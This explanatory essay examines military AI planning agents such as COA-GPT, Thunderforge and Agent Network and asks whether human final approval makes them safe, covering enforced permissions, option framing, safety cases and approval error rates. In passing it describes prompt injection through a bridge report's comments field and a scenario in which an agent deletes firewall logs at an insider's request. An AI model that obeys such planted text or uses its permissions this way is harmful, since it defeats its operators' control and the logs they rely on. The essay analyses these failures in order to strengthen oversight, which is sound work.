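# Narrow AI planning agents in the military: does human final approval make them safe?

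## What does an AI planning agent do in a military headquarters?

A military planning agent is an AI system that works through several steps, using data and software tools, to produce all or part of a military plan. It works in a headquarters, where officers known as the staff prepare plans for a commander. The agent searches reports, drafts candidate plans, runs them through simulations and writes up how they compare. An authorised person, the approver, then accepts or refuses the plan. This step is called final approval, and nothing in the plan may go ahead without it. Early American users include the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces across a region such as the Pacific or Europe.

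Staff planning a major operation have to go through target locations, unit readiness reports, transport timetables, the load limits of bridges and seaports, and stocks of everything from ammunition to spare parts (Breaking Defense, *AI for war plans*, 2025). Many of these records sit in old computer systems that cannot exchange data, so officers spend hundreds of hours collecting them before anyone can analyse them. The case for AI in headquarters is that it would relieve officers of this tedious work and speed up planning. Tadross and Jonker, writing for Scale AI, a company that sells planning agents, complain in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (2026) that American operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are written.

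### From the mission to the written order

The US Army's planning procedure, the military decision-making process, has seven steps, and joint headquarters use a very similar procedure. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested an AI planner on a scenario called Operation TigerClaw, in which a task force has to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side.

A higher headquarters first sends an order with the mission and the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result it must reach. The staff then analyses the mission to establish the exact task, the available forces, the terrain and the enemy's situation. In TigerClaw, there are sixteen friendly units, seventeen hostile units and four bridges, and the enemy defends the main crossings.

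Next the staff develops courses of action (COAs), each of which is a complete candidate plan. One COA might send the whole force over a single bridge, and another might split it among several. Each COA has to be feasible with the time, space and resources available, suitable for accomplishing the mission, acceptable in what it risks for what it gains, and clearly different from the others.

The fourth step is a wargame. An officer plays the enemy, and the staff works through move, reaction and counter-move. For example, if the tanks reach the bridge and the enemy artillery opens fire, the staff decides how to respond. In the fifth step, the staff compares the COAs against criteria such as expected losses and time. The commander then picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to try again. Last, the staff turns the choice into a written order that gives every unit its task.

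Commanders guide the staff throughout planning, but the final choice of plan is the only part they do alone. Before that choice, the staff has decided which facts matter, picked two or three plans to consider, and judged how each fared against an imagined enemy. Whoever does that work, whether an officer or software, determines the options the commander chooses from.

### Where AI enters

In 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, asked industry for software covering every substantial step of this except the commander's choice. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) lists the tools requested, which would summarise large volumes of planning information and pick out patterns, draft plans and orders, and automatically wargame courses of action and set out their advantages,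 disadvantages and risks.

Actual use is patchier, though assessing courses of action (COAs) was an early application. Bob Stephenson, who directs requirements and resources at US Indo-Pacific Command, said in May 2025 that the command was already using a large language model to assess COAs, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Students at the US Army's staff college have also wargamed COAs with AI, after two hours of training on how to write prompts and override the machine, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's first wargame with AI, held on 28 November 2025, when NATO was still testing whether such teams of people and software are viable.

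Mission analysis, the second step, is harder to hand over to AI. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, told a conference in November 2026 that AI had proved useful in recognising targets, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports his reasoning that software speeds up research and queries, but an analyst still has to work out what the findings mean.

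According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, once the commander has chosen, agents could rapidly publish the orders that follow from the choice, saving hundreds of hours of staff work in each planning cycle. Publishing orders is more consequential than drafting them, because troops move once an order goes out.

### Inside the agent

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it only produces text, so an agent adds ordinary software that gives the model a goal, carries out the searches and calculations that the model's output calls for, adds the results to the text, and runs the model again.

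In Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026), Stephenson gives the example of a ship moving into position to launch a missile. Planning the move means working out whether the ship has enough fuel to get there, whether it will need refuelling on the way back, what state the launcher and the weapon are in, and what reloading will involve. The answers affect one another, and Indo-Pacific Command is trying to build "agentic workflows" that handle such problems at scale.

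Suppose a planner gives an agent that goal. The model first breaks it into tasks, roughly one per question. It writes a query for the fuel records, and the surrounding software runs the query and returns the figure. The same happens for tankers, launchers and missile stocks, and the model drafts a schedule from the results. A simulator, or a second model instructed to find faults, then checks the draft and might find, for example, that the only tanker nearby is due elsewhere that day. The model revises the draft, and the cycle repeats until the draft passes or the agent reaches a limit on time or attempts. A staff officer receives the draft only after this cycle ends.

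A chatbot stops after each answer, so its user can read every intermediate result before choosing the next prompt. An agent feeds those results straight into its next step. If it builds a schedule from a week-old fuel record, the schedule will contain the same error, and the officer who reads the schedule may never see the fuel figure.

Staffs have used optimisation software for much longer than language models. An analyst writes the problem as mathematics, for example as choosing the shipping schedule *x* that minimises total time *T(x)*, subject to limits on fuel, berths and loads. A solver then finds the best schedule for the problem as written, and for many kinds of problem it can prove that no schedule is better. But it ignores anything the analyst leaves out of the equations. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in simulation, is rigid in another way.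 One such program that Goecks and Waytowich used for comparison needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn one scenario, TigerClaw. A language model takes the commander's intent as a paragraph of prose and can handle a new map without retraining, but it offers no proof that its plan is the best one, or even a feasible one.

The two kinds of software combine well, since an agent can hand the arithmetic to a solver. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* includes an argument for doing so from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces, and Sikka concludes that it will make mistakes on tasks that need more computation than that. Tools weaken this objection considerably because the heavy computation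 then happens outside the model, but the model still has to choose the right tool and give it the right problem.

An agent also needs access to records. The first recommendation in case studies of AI decision support by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is to make the necessary data digitally available. The model that an agent runs on can also change. In early 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the tools of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Indo-Pacific Command, which had integrated AI throughout its headquarters, had to speed up a plan to become "model-neutral". After such a switch, a staff officer may see the same databases and screens even though a different model writes the plans.

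### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before acting, while a system with a human on the loop proceeds unless a person stops it. If that person is busy, asleep or out of contact, only the second system goes ahead with the plan.

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends but does not carry out the decision, so a person remains in the loop at the last step. One headquarters can use such systems for some tasks and systems that act automatically for others. Stephenson said that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of Indo-Pacific Command, insists on human agency in offensive weapons, while systems that defend against incoming fire have much more latitude to act automatically.

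Vendors use the terms more loosely. Tadross and Jonker want to move commanders from "in the loop", which they equate with manually reviewing every data packet, to "on the loop", where the commander sets strategic intent and orchestrates the machine's logic. But being in the loop only requires that the plan not go ahead until a human approves it, so a commander who sets the intent and later approves the finished plan is still in the loop. It is unclear whether Tadross and Jonker would keep that approval step. They deny that their proposal surrenders human control, yet they also want agents that execute complex actions faster than any human staff could, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for a human to approve the plan.

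### Three systems

Goecks and Waytowich built COA-GPT, a now outdated planning system, at the US Army Research Laboratory and presented it in April 2024. It ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, with no special military training. The prompt supplied the doctrine in a few sentences that named the forms of manoeuvre (envelopment, flank attack, penetration and so on), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. It also required a command for every friendly unit, either to move to a point and fight whatever was on the way or to engage a particular enemy unit. Within seconds the model returned a course of action with a name, a short rationale and a list of commands, which the system drew on a map. A commander could then ask for changes in plain English.

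The researchers tested the system in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II, in which the game's siege tanks represented Abrams tanks. The enemy was simple, with ground units that held fixed positions and one aviation unit that flew a fixed patrol. For each version of the system, the researchers generated five courses of action and simulated each one ten times. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's mean score, though with heavier friendly losses.

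That feedback consisted of the same two instructions every time. One sent both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and the other gave one bridge to the scout unit alone and split the rest of the ground force between the two enemy artillery positions. The experiment therefore shows that a model could follow a correction, but it could not test whether a commander would have noticed that the plan needed one. The simulations also ran after the human had approved the COA, whereas an Army staff wargames its plans before the commander chooses one. COA-GPT barely counts as an agent, since it answered and took corrections but did not seek out data.

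Thunderforge fits the definition better. The Defense Innovation Unit announced the prototype contract on 5 March 2025, with Scale AI leading, Microsoft supplying language models and the defence company Anduril supplying modelling and simulation software. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive it first, for developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and making strategic assessments. Scale AI promised in its announcement, *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), that the agents would work "always under human oversight".

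Planning agents can also review plans that people have written. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* relays an IEEE Spectrum account in which several agents critique a war plan in parallel, each from the standpoint of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that the human planners overlooked. If a reviewing agent misses a flaw, the plan is no worse than it was before the review, whereas a drafting agent's mistakes add new flaws to the plan.

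Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage. By October 2026 Thunderforge was in use at both commands, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that appears to draw on a Scale AI eBook. The digest reports that AI made mission analysis 36% faster. Scale AI's advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies that figure to planning as a whole. In *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*, Paparo (2026) told the Senate in April about the command's advances in AI and named a sustainment tool and two systems developed with the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not Thunderforge. He was listing first prototypes, so the omission is only weak evidence that Thunderforge was not in use. The evidence for routine use comes mainly from Scale AI, which sells the product.

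Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on 25 June 2026, uses agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Thunderforge, by contrast, works from a plan or problem that a planner brings to it. The Department of War (DOW), as the US Department of Defense is now called, announced Agent Network in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a newer firm that makes software for coordinating agents. All US combatant commands already use Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

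The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". By that description, it is a decision-support system with a human in the loop. The assurance covers what happens to the options that reach a commander, but not who, if anyone, looks at the findings that the agents pass over.

Agent Network also covers much more than planning. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) described the project as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed the office in charge of the project in November 2026 and that existing programmes continue. Agents are also spreading through the department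 outside its flagship projects. An intelligence security official with no direct part in Agent Network told Defense One that there was great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but acknowledged that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

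## What makes the agent's role narrow and the human approval real?

Calling a product a planning agent reveals little about what it can do. According to *Lost in Definition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, companies disagree on what counts as an agent. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey appears to include them. A headquarters that orders "agentic capabilities" could therefore receive a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than it realised.

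An agent's scope is everything it is permitted to do, and an agent is narrow if its scope is small. Scope has six parts: the tasks the agent takes on, the data it may read, the tools it may use, how long it runs unattended, what it can change in the world, and who decides when it must ask a human. An agent can be narrow in one respect and wide in another. For example, an agent that only summarises intelligence reports has a narrow task, but if it can read every report in the command, anyone who hijacks it may be able to read them too.

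### Instructions and permissions

The people who set up an agent can write a limit into the model's instructions, or they can build it into the accounts, software and network connections around the model, where the agent cannot alter it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives detailed official advice on such limits. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with the American agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

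In one of its scenarios, an agent installs security updates on an organisation's computers and has permission to write almost anywhere in their file systems. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it to. An instruction forbidding this might have helped, but a language model receives both the instruction and the insider's request as text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow the instruction. If the agent's account had no right to delete logs, the deletion would fail whatever the model wrote.

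Now suppose that a brigade uses an agent to draft resupply routes. A supply officer has to get fuel and ammunition to three battalions within two days. The agent reads the records, works out routes and a timetable, and saves a draft. The officer approves or refuses the draft and, after approving it, sends the movement order from a separate system. The brigade could write each limit as an instruction or enforce it:

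| Part of the scope | Written as an instruction | Enforced from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | "Only draft resupply routes." | The software accepts requests only on a route-planning form and rejects any output that is not a route plan. |
| Data | "Use only road, truck and stock records." | The agent's account opens those three databases and no others. |
| Tools | "Use the map and the route solver." | The software runs only those two programs, whatever the model requests. |
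| Time unattended | "Stop after an hour." | A timer outside the agent ends the run, and the agent's login expires. |
| Effects | "Do not send orders." | The account can write to one drafts folder and has no connection to the system that sends orders. |
| When to ask a human | "Ask if anything looks risky." | The run halts in cases the officer has listed, such as any route within range of enemy artillery. |

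The enforced limit on tasks is the weakest of these. Software can check that the output is a route plan, but a route plan can contain other decisions. If there are too few trucks, the timetable also determines which battalion waits an extra day for ammunition, and the commander may well regard that as a tactical decision. To keep the task narrow, the officer has to set the priorities first. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse their operators and lead to misuse.

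Limiting the data an agent can read guards against planted instructions as well as leaks. Whatever the agent reads becomes part of the text that the model continues, so an enemy who can type into the comments field of a bridge report can plant an instruction there, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent with fewer sources gives the enemy fewer places to try this. But an agent without access to flood warnings may send trucks down a flooded road.

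Limiting an agent to a few tools does little to narrow its role if one of those tools runs any program the model writes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions, but they also warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated.

How long an agent runs matters because each step builds on the one before. The agencies recommend logins that expire when the job is done and controls that interrupt long-running tasks. An agent can make many queries in an hour, so it also makes sense to cap the number of steps.

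The limit on effects does the most for safety, since the worst the resupply agent can do by itself is save a bad draft. But this is true only while nothing else acts on the drafts. Suppose the fuel depot later installs its own agent, which reserves fuel as soon as a draft appears. Saving a draft now ties up fuel, even though the resupply agent's permissions haven't changed. The agencies describe a similar chain in a purchasing department, where other agents come to trust a procurement agent's output. An attacker who takes control of one minor tool gains the procurement agent's excessive privileges and can approve payments, and the logs look legitimate.

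On the last row of the table, the agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when a human must approve. An agent that misjudges a risk is likely to also misjudge whether to ask about it. Fixed rules cover only foreseen cases, so the agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The two approaches are compatible if the agent may ask more often than the rules require, but never less often.

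Enforced limits can fail too. If a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can use a permission that should have expired, so the agencies recommend checking at every request. They also recommend barring agents from changing their own privileges and from writing to the logs that record their actions. In a notice that August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities as one factor that makes unsafe actions by agents more likely. Breaking the software that enforces a permission defeats the permission, although this is usually much harder than writing a misleading sentence.

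The guidance also advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is awkward for armed forces. NSA (2026) encourages organisations in the defence sector to review the guidance and adopt its security measures. Taken literally, the advice excludes most operational planning, where the data is secret and mistakes can kill people. A headquarters could reply that drafting is low-risk because a draft does nothing until someone approves it, but that argument depends entirely on how good the approval is.

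### What approval requires

In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, gave the assurance that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). That assurance would hold even if a person clicked "approve" on every plan. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, call this problem nominal human control. It arises when an organisation includes a human mainly to satisfy policy, and that person has too little time, understanding or power to affect what the system does. That person may still take the blame when something goes wrong.

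Boardman and McNeish, who work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, also describe a NATO group's attempt to make human control testable. The group worked from six dimensions: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. It then drafted example engineering requirements for each. The time requirement calls for sufficient time to understand the situation and the state of the system, predict what the system will do, decide, and act. "Sufficient" is a placeholder in these drafts, and each project has to replace it with something measurable, because otherwise a supplier can call almost any amount of time sufficient. For the resupply agent, the requirement might be that nine in ten trained officers find a planted bridge error within fifteen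 minutes.

The NATO dimensions cover AI systems in general. The approver of a plan needs the authority to refuse it, enough time, access to the agent's assumptions and sources, the expertise to judge them, and real alternatives. The headquarters also has to make sure that it carries out the plan the approver accepted and sends any changed plan back for approval.

**Authority and time.** An approver may have the formal right to refuse a plan but be unable to use it. If nobody in the brigade can still plan routes by hand, refusing the draft leaves the battalions without fuel. The approver therefore needs a fallback, such as an older plan or a staff officer who can write a new one. Rank also matters, and CSIS recommends examining whether junior officers feel able to question the machine's recommendations. Review time should be counted only up to the last moment when a correction could still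 take effect. A supply officer who receives the draft twenty minutes before the trucks leave can read it but can do little to fix a mistake.

**Assumptions and sources.** The supply officer needs to know that the agent took a bridge's load limit from a survey, when the survey took place, and what the agent assumed about enemy artillery. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from. They also point out that an agent with access to good records may still fill gaps with what its model learned in training, often without marking where. CSET adds that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. A source list written by the model is therefore weaker evidence than a log in which separate software records every query and result. If the log contains no query about a bridge,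 the load limit in the draft did not come from the records.

**Expertise.** *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an essay from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, raises the question of whether control is meaningful when an operator approves a targeting decision by a neural network whose reasoning the operator cannot grasp. The answer depends on what the approver has to check. A supply officer can compare truck weights with bridge limits without knowing anything about neural networks, but has no similar way to check a forecast that the enemy will not shell the road tonight. CSET similarly distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from those that involve human interactions, for which it says accurate models do not exist. An opaque model is therefore a smaller problem for logistics than for wargaming an enemy's response. CSET also recommends training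 operators in the system's limitations and formally examining those involved in lethal operations.

**A lock on the approved version.** The order system should carry out only the file the officer approved. The agencies recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. When the officer approves the plan, software computes a short fingerprint of the file, *h = H(plan)*, and the officer signs it with a secret key. Before sending anything, the order system checks the signature and computes the fingerprint of the file it has received. If any person or agent has changed even one road since approval, the two fingerprints will differ and the system will reject the file. The agent must have no access to the key. The officer must also sign the full plan, because a signature on a one-page summary leaves the rest open to change. The lock guarantees only that the two versions match, so it won't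 stop a bad plan that the officer has approved.

**Renewed approval.** A plan can also go out of date without changing. If shelling destroys a bridge the plan relies on overnight, the plan's fingerprint still matches in the morning. Approval therefore needs an expiry time and a list of events that cancel it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank IAPS, gives an example from targeting. An analyst has picked a target and received strike options when new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft and other assets already in place. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius and comes with a new estimate of civilian harm, so the commander can no longer use the earlier options to judge what the strike might do.

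Sending every change back would overwhelm the approver, so the headquarters has to decide in advance which changes are small enough not to need new approval. A thirty-minute delay might qualify, but the use of a different bridge would have to be approved. Boardman and McNeish list rapidly reassessing human control during an operation as one of the challenges that still need work.

### Option framing

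Option framing means that the approver chooses only among the options the agent shows, which are only some of the workable plans. An approver who judges plans perfectly will pick the best one shown, but the agent may have left out a far better one. The approver can also reject every option, but must first suspect that something is missing.

In the resupply case, the agent might offer three plans with different departure times, all crossing the eastern bridge because that road is the fastest. The officer compares them carefully and picks the best, but none of them uses a slower western road that is out of range of the enemy's guns. Everything in the three plans is accurate, so checking every figure would not reveal the omission.

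Ranking and wording have subtler effects, since people may look hardest at the top of a list. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution, argue that ranking, framing and narrowing the options constrains human judgment before the human engages. In the second part of the essay, they sort AI systems into five levels of autonomy and place this effect at level two, where the system only advises and the human still holds primary authority. Most planning agents belong at that level. They add that early systems for intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the options people perceive, but they give no example or measurement.

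Human staffs also frame a commander's options, but officers often disagree, and the commander can ask the one who lost the argument. If a single model writes all the COAs, they may all leave out the same considerations. But an agent can draft thirty routes about as easily as three, so with the right settings it could show the officer more of *F* than a tired staff would.

CSIS notes that the courses of action a system produces depend partly on which databases engineers let it read and on how the interface presents the results. Narrowing an agent's access to data makes it safer to run but may also shrink *K*, because an agent that cannot read the ferry timetable will not propose a ferry. The approver should at least know which records the agent could not open.

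As partial remedies, the headquarters can require options that differ in some specified way, such as the bridge they use, and ask for a list of rejected plans with the reason each was rejected. A staff officer can also sketch one plan before seeing any of the agent's. This takes some of the time the agent was meant to save, but it is the only one of these remedies that does not depend on the agent's search.

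### Putting human judgment earlier

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Annett and Giordano argue that final human approval comes too late to correct how an AI system has framed a decision. By the time a person is asked to approve a strike, they write, algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that leave little choice. They also reject human approval of every intermediate step, because it would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose building the commander's intent into the software before it starts.

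They describe this with a model borrowed from signal processing. *A(f)* is the agent's behaviour, sorted by how often each part of it changes. The mission's purpose hardly changes, so it has a low frequency *f*, while dodging a roadblock has a high one. A weighting function *W(f)* strengthens or weakens each part, much as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble, and the result *S(f)* is what the system does. If this works like an ordinary filter, then *S(f) = W(f) × A(f)*. In dangerous conditions, the commander's settings might reduce rapid improvisation without changing the mission's purpose.

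As an engineering proposal, this is still very thin. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a military decision or how to turn a sentence of intent into a curve, and they report no tests. They also use *S(f)* inconsistently, for the system's realised behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in the figure caption.

The underlying idea does not need the spectrum, however, and ordinary optimisation can show what it would cost. Suppose the eastern route takes three hours and loses two trucks on average, while the western route takes five hours and loses half a truck on average. The commander sets a weight *w*, the number of hours' delay worth accepting to save one truck, and the agent picks the route with the lower score:

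*score = hours + w × expected trucks lost*

The eastern route scores *3 + 2w* and the western *5 + 0.5w*, so the agent chooses the western route whenever the weight *w* is above 4/3, or one hour and twenty minutes per truck. Setting *w* is therefore a real exercise of command. But the commander has to decide how many hours a truck and its crew are worth before seeing either route, and a commander who says "one hour" without much thought gets the eastern route every time. Unlike a mistaken approval, which affects one plan, an error in *w* affects every plan until someone notices it.

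In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano warn that as human authority moves upstream into design and programming, it spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes less clear who is responsible for an outcome. Their own proposal also moves authority upstream. They respond that responsibility should extend to the architecture that produces decisions, but a commander who is responsible for a weighting function needs to understand it, and in practice a technician may be the one who translates the commander's intent into numbers.

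The case for setting limits in advance is stronger when no one can intervene later. Boardman and McNeish point to lost communications and close-in defences that must react faster than a person can. In such cases, a commander can limit the time, area and permitted actions beforehand. A headquarters planning tomorrow's resupply usually has hours, so it can set limits in advance and still examine the finished plan.

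Annett and Giordano's earlier version of the proposal, in the second part of *Losing the Loop*, is closer to this. It requires transparent outputs, logs that others can audit, and human checkpoints when a decision crosses set thresholds. Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further for targeting and want a human to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the cycle. Every checkpoint adds review time and time spent waiting for a free reviewer, so it makes sense to place checkpoints where a choice closes off others. For the resupply agent, the best place is probably just before it starts to search. The officer could spend five minutes confirming the priorities, the weight on losses and the list of usable roads, and might notice that the western road is missing.

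## Why should human approval make AI planning safer?

Even if a headquarters restricts its agent, locks the approved version and gives the approver plenty of time, it may still not know whether the arrangement is safe enough to use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power settle such questions with a safety case. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for British defence contractors, defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". "Safe" here means free from unacceptable harm, so some risk may remain. Because the argument applies only to the stated use and environment, a safety case for an agent that drafts resupply routes on exercise does not cover the same agent under shellfire, let alone an agent that picks targets.

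Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the two. For the brigade's resupply agent, one piece of the case might run:

- Claim: the agent cannot send a movement order.
- Argument: only the order system can send orders, and the agent's account has no connection to it.
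- Evidence: engineers logged in with the agent's account, tried to reach the order system and failed.
- Conditions: the network is the one the engineers tested, and no other software acts on the agent's drafts.

The fuel depot's agent would break the last condition because it acts on drafts. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the ministry's online safety manual, advises engineers to document such dependencies, for example by arguing that one system is safe given that another is in a certain configuration.

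In its guidance on the standard, the Ministry of Defence counts personnel, training and organisation as parts of a military system. A headquarters that halves the time an approver has to read a plan has therefore changed the system, even if the software stays the same.

Writing a safety case also means looking for reasons it might be wrong. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to use methods that can detect evidence against the case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) calls for attempts to refute the case throughout the system's life and accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion. By comparison, the Pentagon's assurance that commanders stay in charge of Agent Network is a claim without supporting evidence.

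### The chain of claims

The claim at the top is that the agent's plans, after human approval, are safe enough to carry out. It depends on six others:

1. The agent cannot act without approval.
2. Few of its plans are bad.
3. The approver catches most of the bad ones.
4. The approver's mistakes differ from the agent's.
5. All of this still holds under wartime pressure.
6. Any change of scope reopens the case.

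A bad plan here means one the commander would refuse if they knew everything they could learn from the headquarters' own people and records. This definition excludes good plans that fail through bad luck but includes plans that look fine only because the agent omitted a much better road.

If the agent can act alone, a plan may take effect before anyone has judged it, and nothing later in the list can help. The claim that the agent cannot act alone can have very strong evidence, because engineers can inspect its permissions and try to get round them. Under ASEMS, arguments whose conclusion follows from the evidence rank above arguments that extrapolate from it, and expert judgement ranks last. Arguments based on test scores for plans and approvers require extrapolation, and before a war, predictions of how people will act under wartime pressure rest largely on judgement. The evidence is therefore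 likely to be strongest for the limits on the software and weakest for how people will behave.

If many plans are bad, even a good approver will let a fair number through, and refusing and redrafting plans will use up the time the agent saved. If the approver misses most of the bad plans, safety depends almost entirely on the agent. The agent's accuracy alone does not determine how much human review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

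Human approval adds little safety if the officer and the agent make the same mistakes. For example, the records may give a bridge a load limit of forty tonnes when flood damage has cut it to twenty. The agent sends the trucks over the bridge, and the officer checks the route against the same records and approves it. Even an officer who is excellent at finding arithmetic errors adds no protection by finding them if the agent never makes them. The benefit of approval depends on how many of the agent's actual mistakes the officer catches, so a test with planted errors can overstate it if those errors are of a different kind.

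A second AI model used as a checker has the same weakness if it is closely related to the first. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, tested configurations from a single model family, so their agreement was not independent evidence that they were right. The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) recommends identifying alternative sources of information wherever AI advises an operator. For the bridge, a call to the last unit that crossed it might be enough.

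War can weaken several claims at once. Records go out of date faster and the enemy tries to falsify them, so more plans are bad. The approver also has more plans to read and gets less sleep. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, which degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. If that happens, peacetime test results no longer support the case that approval makes planning safer.

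The argument also holds only for the scope that people examined. ASEMS lists changes that should trigger a revision, including new activities, a new operating environment and use beyond the original design intent. If nobody reopens the case after such a change, the headquarters goes on relying on evidence about a different system. Lee and colleagues point out that the company that owns an AI model may update it outside the user's control, so the system can change without any decision by the headquarters. Such an update could be easier to miss than Indo-Pacific Command's forced move away from Anthropic.

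### How much bad planning can approval remove?

Suppose a share *p* of the agent's plans is bad. The approver catches a share *d* of the bad plans, which is the catch rate, and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good ones. The residual error *r* is the share of approved plans that are still bad:

*r = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]*

The numerator is the bad plans that get through, and the denominator is everything that gets through. Take *p* = 10% and *f* = 10%. These numbers, like all the others in this calculation, are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 are bad and 900 are good:

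| | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad plans approved | 20 | 70 |
| Good plans approved | 810 | 810 |
| Residual error | 20/830 = 2.4% | 70/880 = 8.0% |
| Good plans among those refused | 90 of 170 | 90 of 120 |

Without an approver, 10% of the plans would be bad. Human approval cuts that share by about three quarters if the catch rate is 80%, but only by about a fifth if it is 30%.

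The bottom row shows that even the better approver's refusals are wrong more often than right, because good plans are so much more common. An officer who holds up ninety good plans to stop eighty bad ones will get complaints about the delays, and the easiest response is to refuse fewer plans. A large number of refusals also does not prove that approval works. An approver who refuses plans at random has *d* equal to *f*, so the formula gives *r = p*, and the approved plans are bad just as often as the agent's drafts.

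A better agent may barely reduce the residual error. If a new model writes 50 bad plans in 1,000 instead of 100, but only because it has stopped making mistakes that the approver used to catch, the same 20 bad plans get through and the residual error falls from 2.4% to 2.3%. Wartime pressure could have a much larger effect. If *p* doubles to 20% while the catch rate drops from 80% to 30%, the residual error rises to 16%.

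The formula gives a plan that delays a convoy the same weight as one that gets a hospital shelled, so a headquarters that uses it should calculate it separately for the most serious kinds of mistake.

### Mistakes the approver cannot see

A low catch rate suggests a careless approver, but the fault may lie in what the screen shows. Let *v* be the share of bad plans whose flaw is visible on the approver's screen, and *c* the share of those visible flaws that the approver catches. A bad plan with an invisible flaw looks just like a good plan, so the approver refuses it only at the rate *f*:

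*d = vc + (1 − v)f*

An officer who catches 90% of visible flaws and, as before, refuses 10% of good plans has a catch rate of 80% if the flaw shows in seven out of eight bad plans, but 30% if it shows in only two out of eight. Both columns of the table could therefore describe the same officer, working equally carefully with two different displays. In the second case, even an officer who caught every visible flaw would have a catch rate of only 32.5%, and 7.7% of the approved plans would still be bad.

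Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts that the control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. During the 1979 accident, the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking that too much water was flowing, they shut off the auxiliary pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Watching that reading more carefully would not have helped, because it was wrong.

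Language models make invisible flaws more likely because their wrong answers can be as well written as their right ones. The Ministry of Defence warns that "credibly incorrect outputs" may mislead operators into poor decisions. Showing the approver the agent's sources and assumptions would help, though every added item takes time to read.

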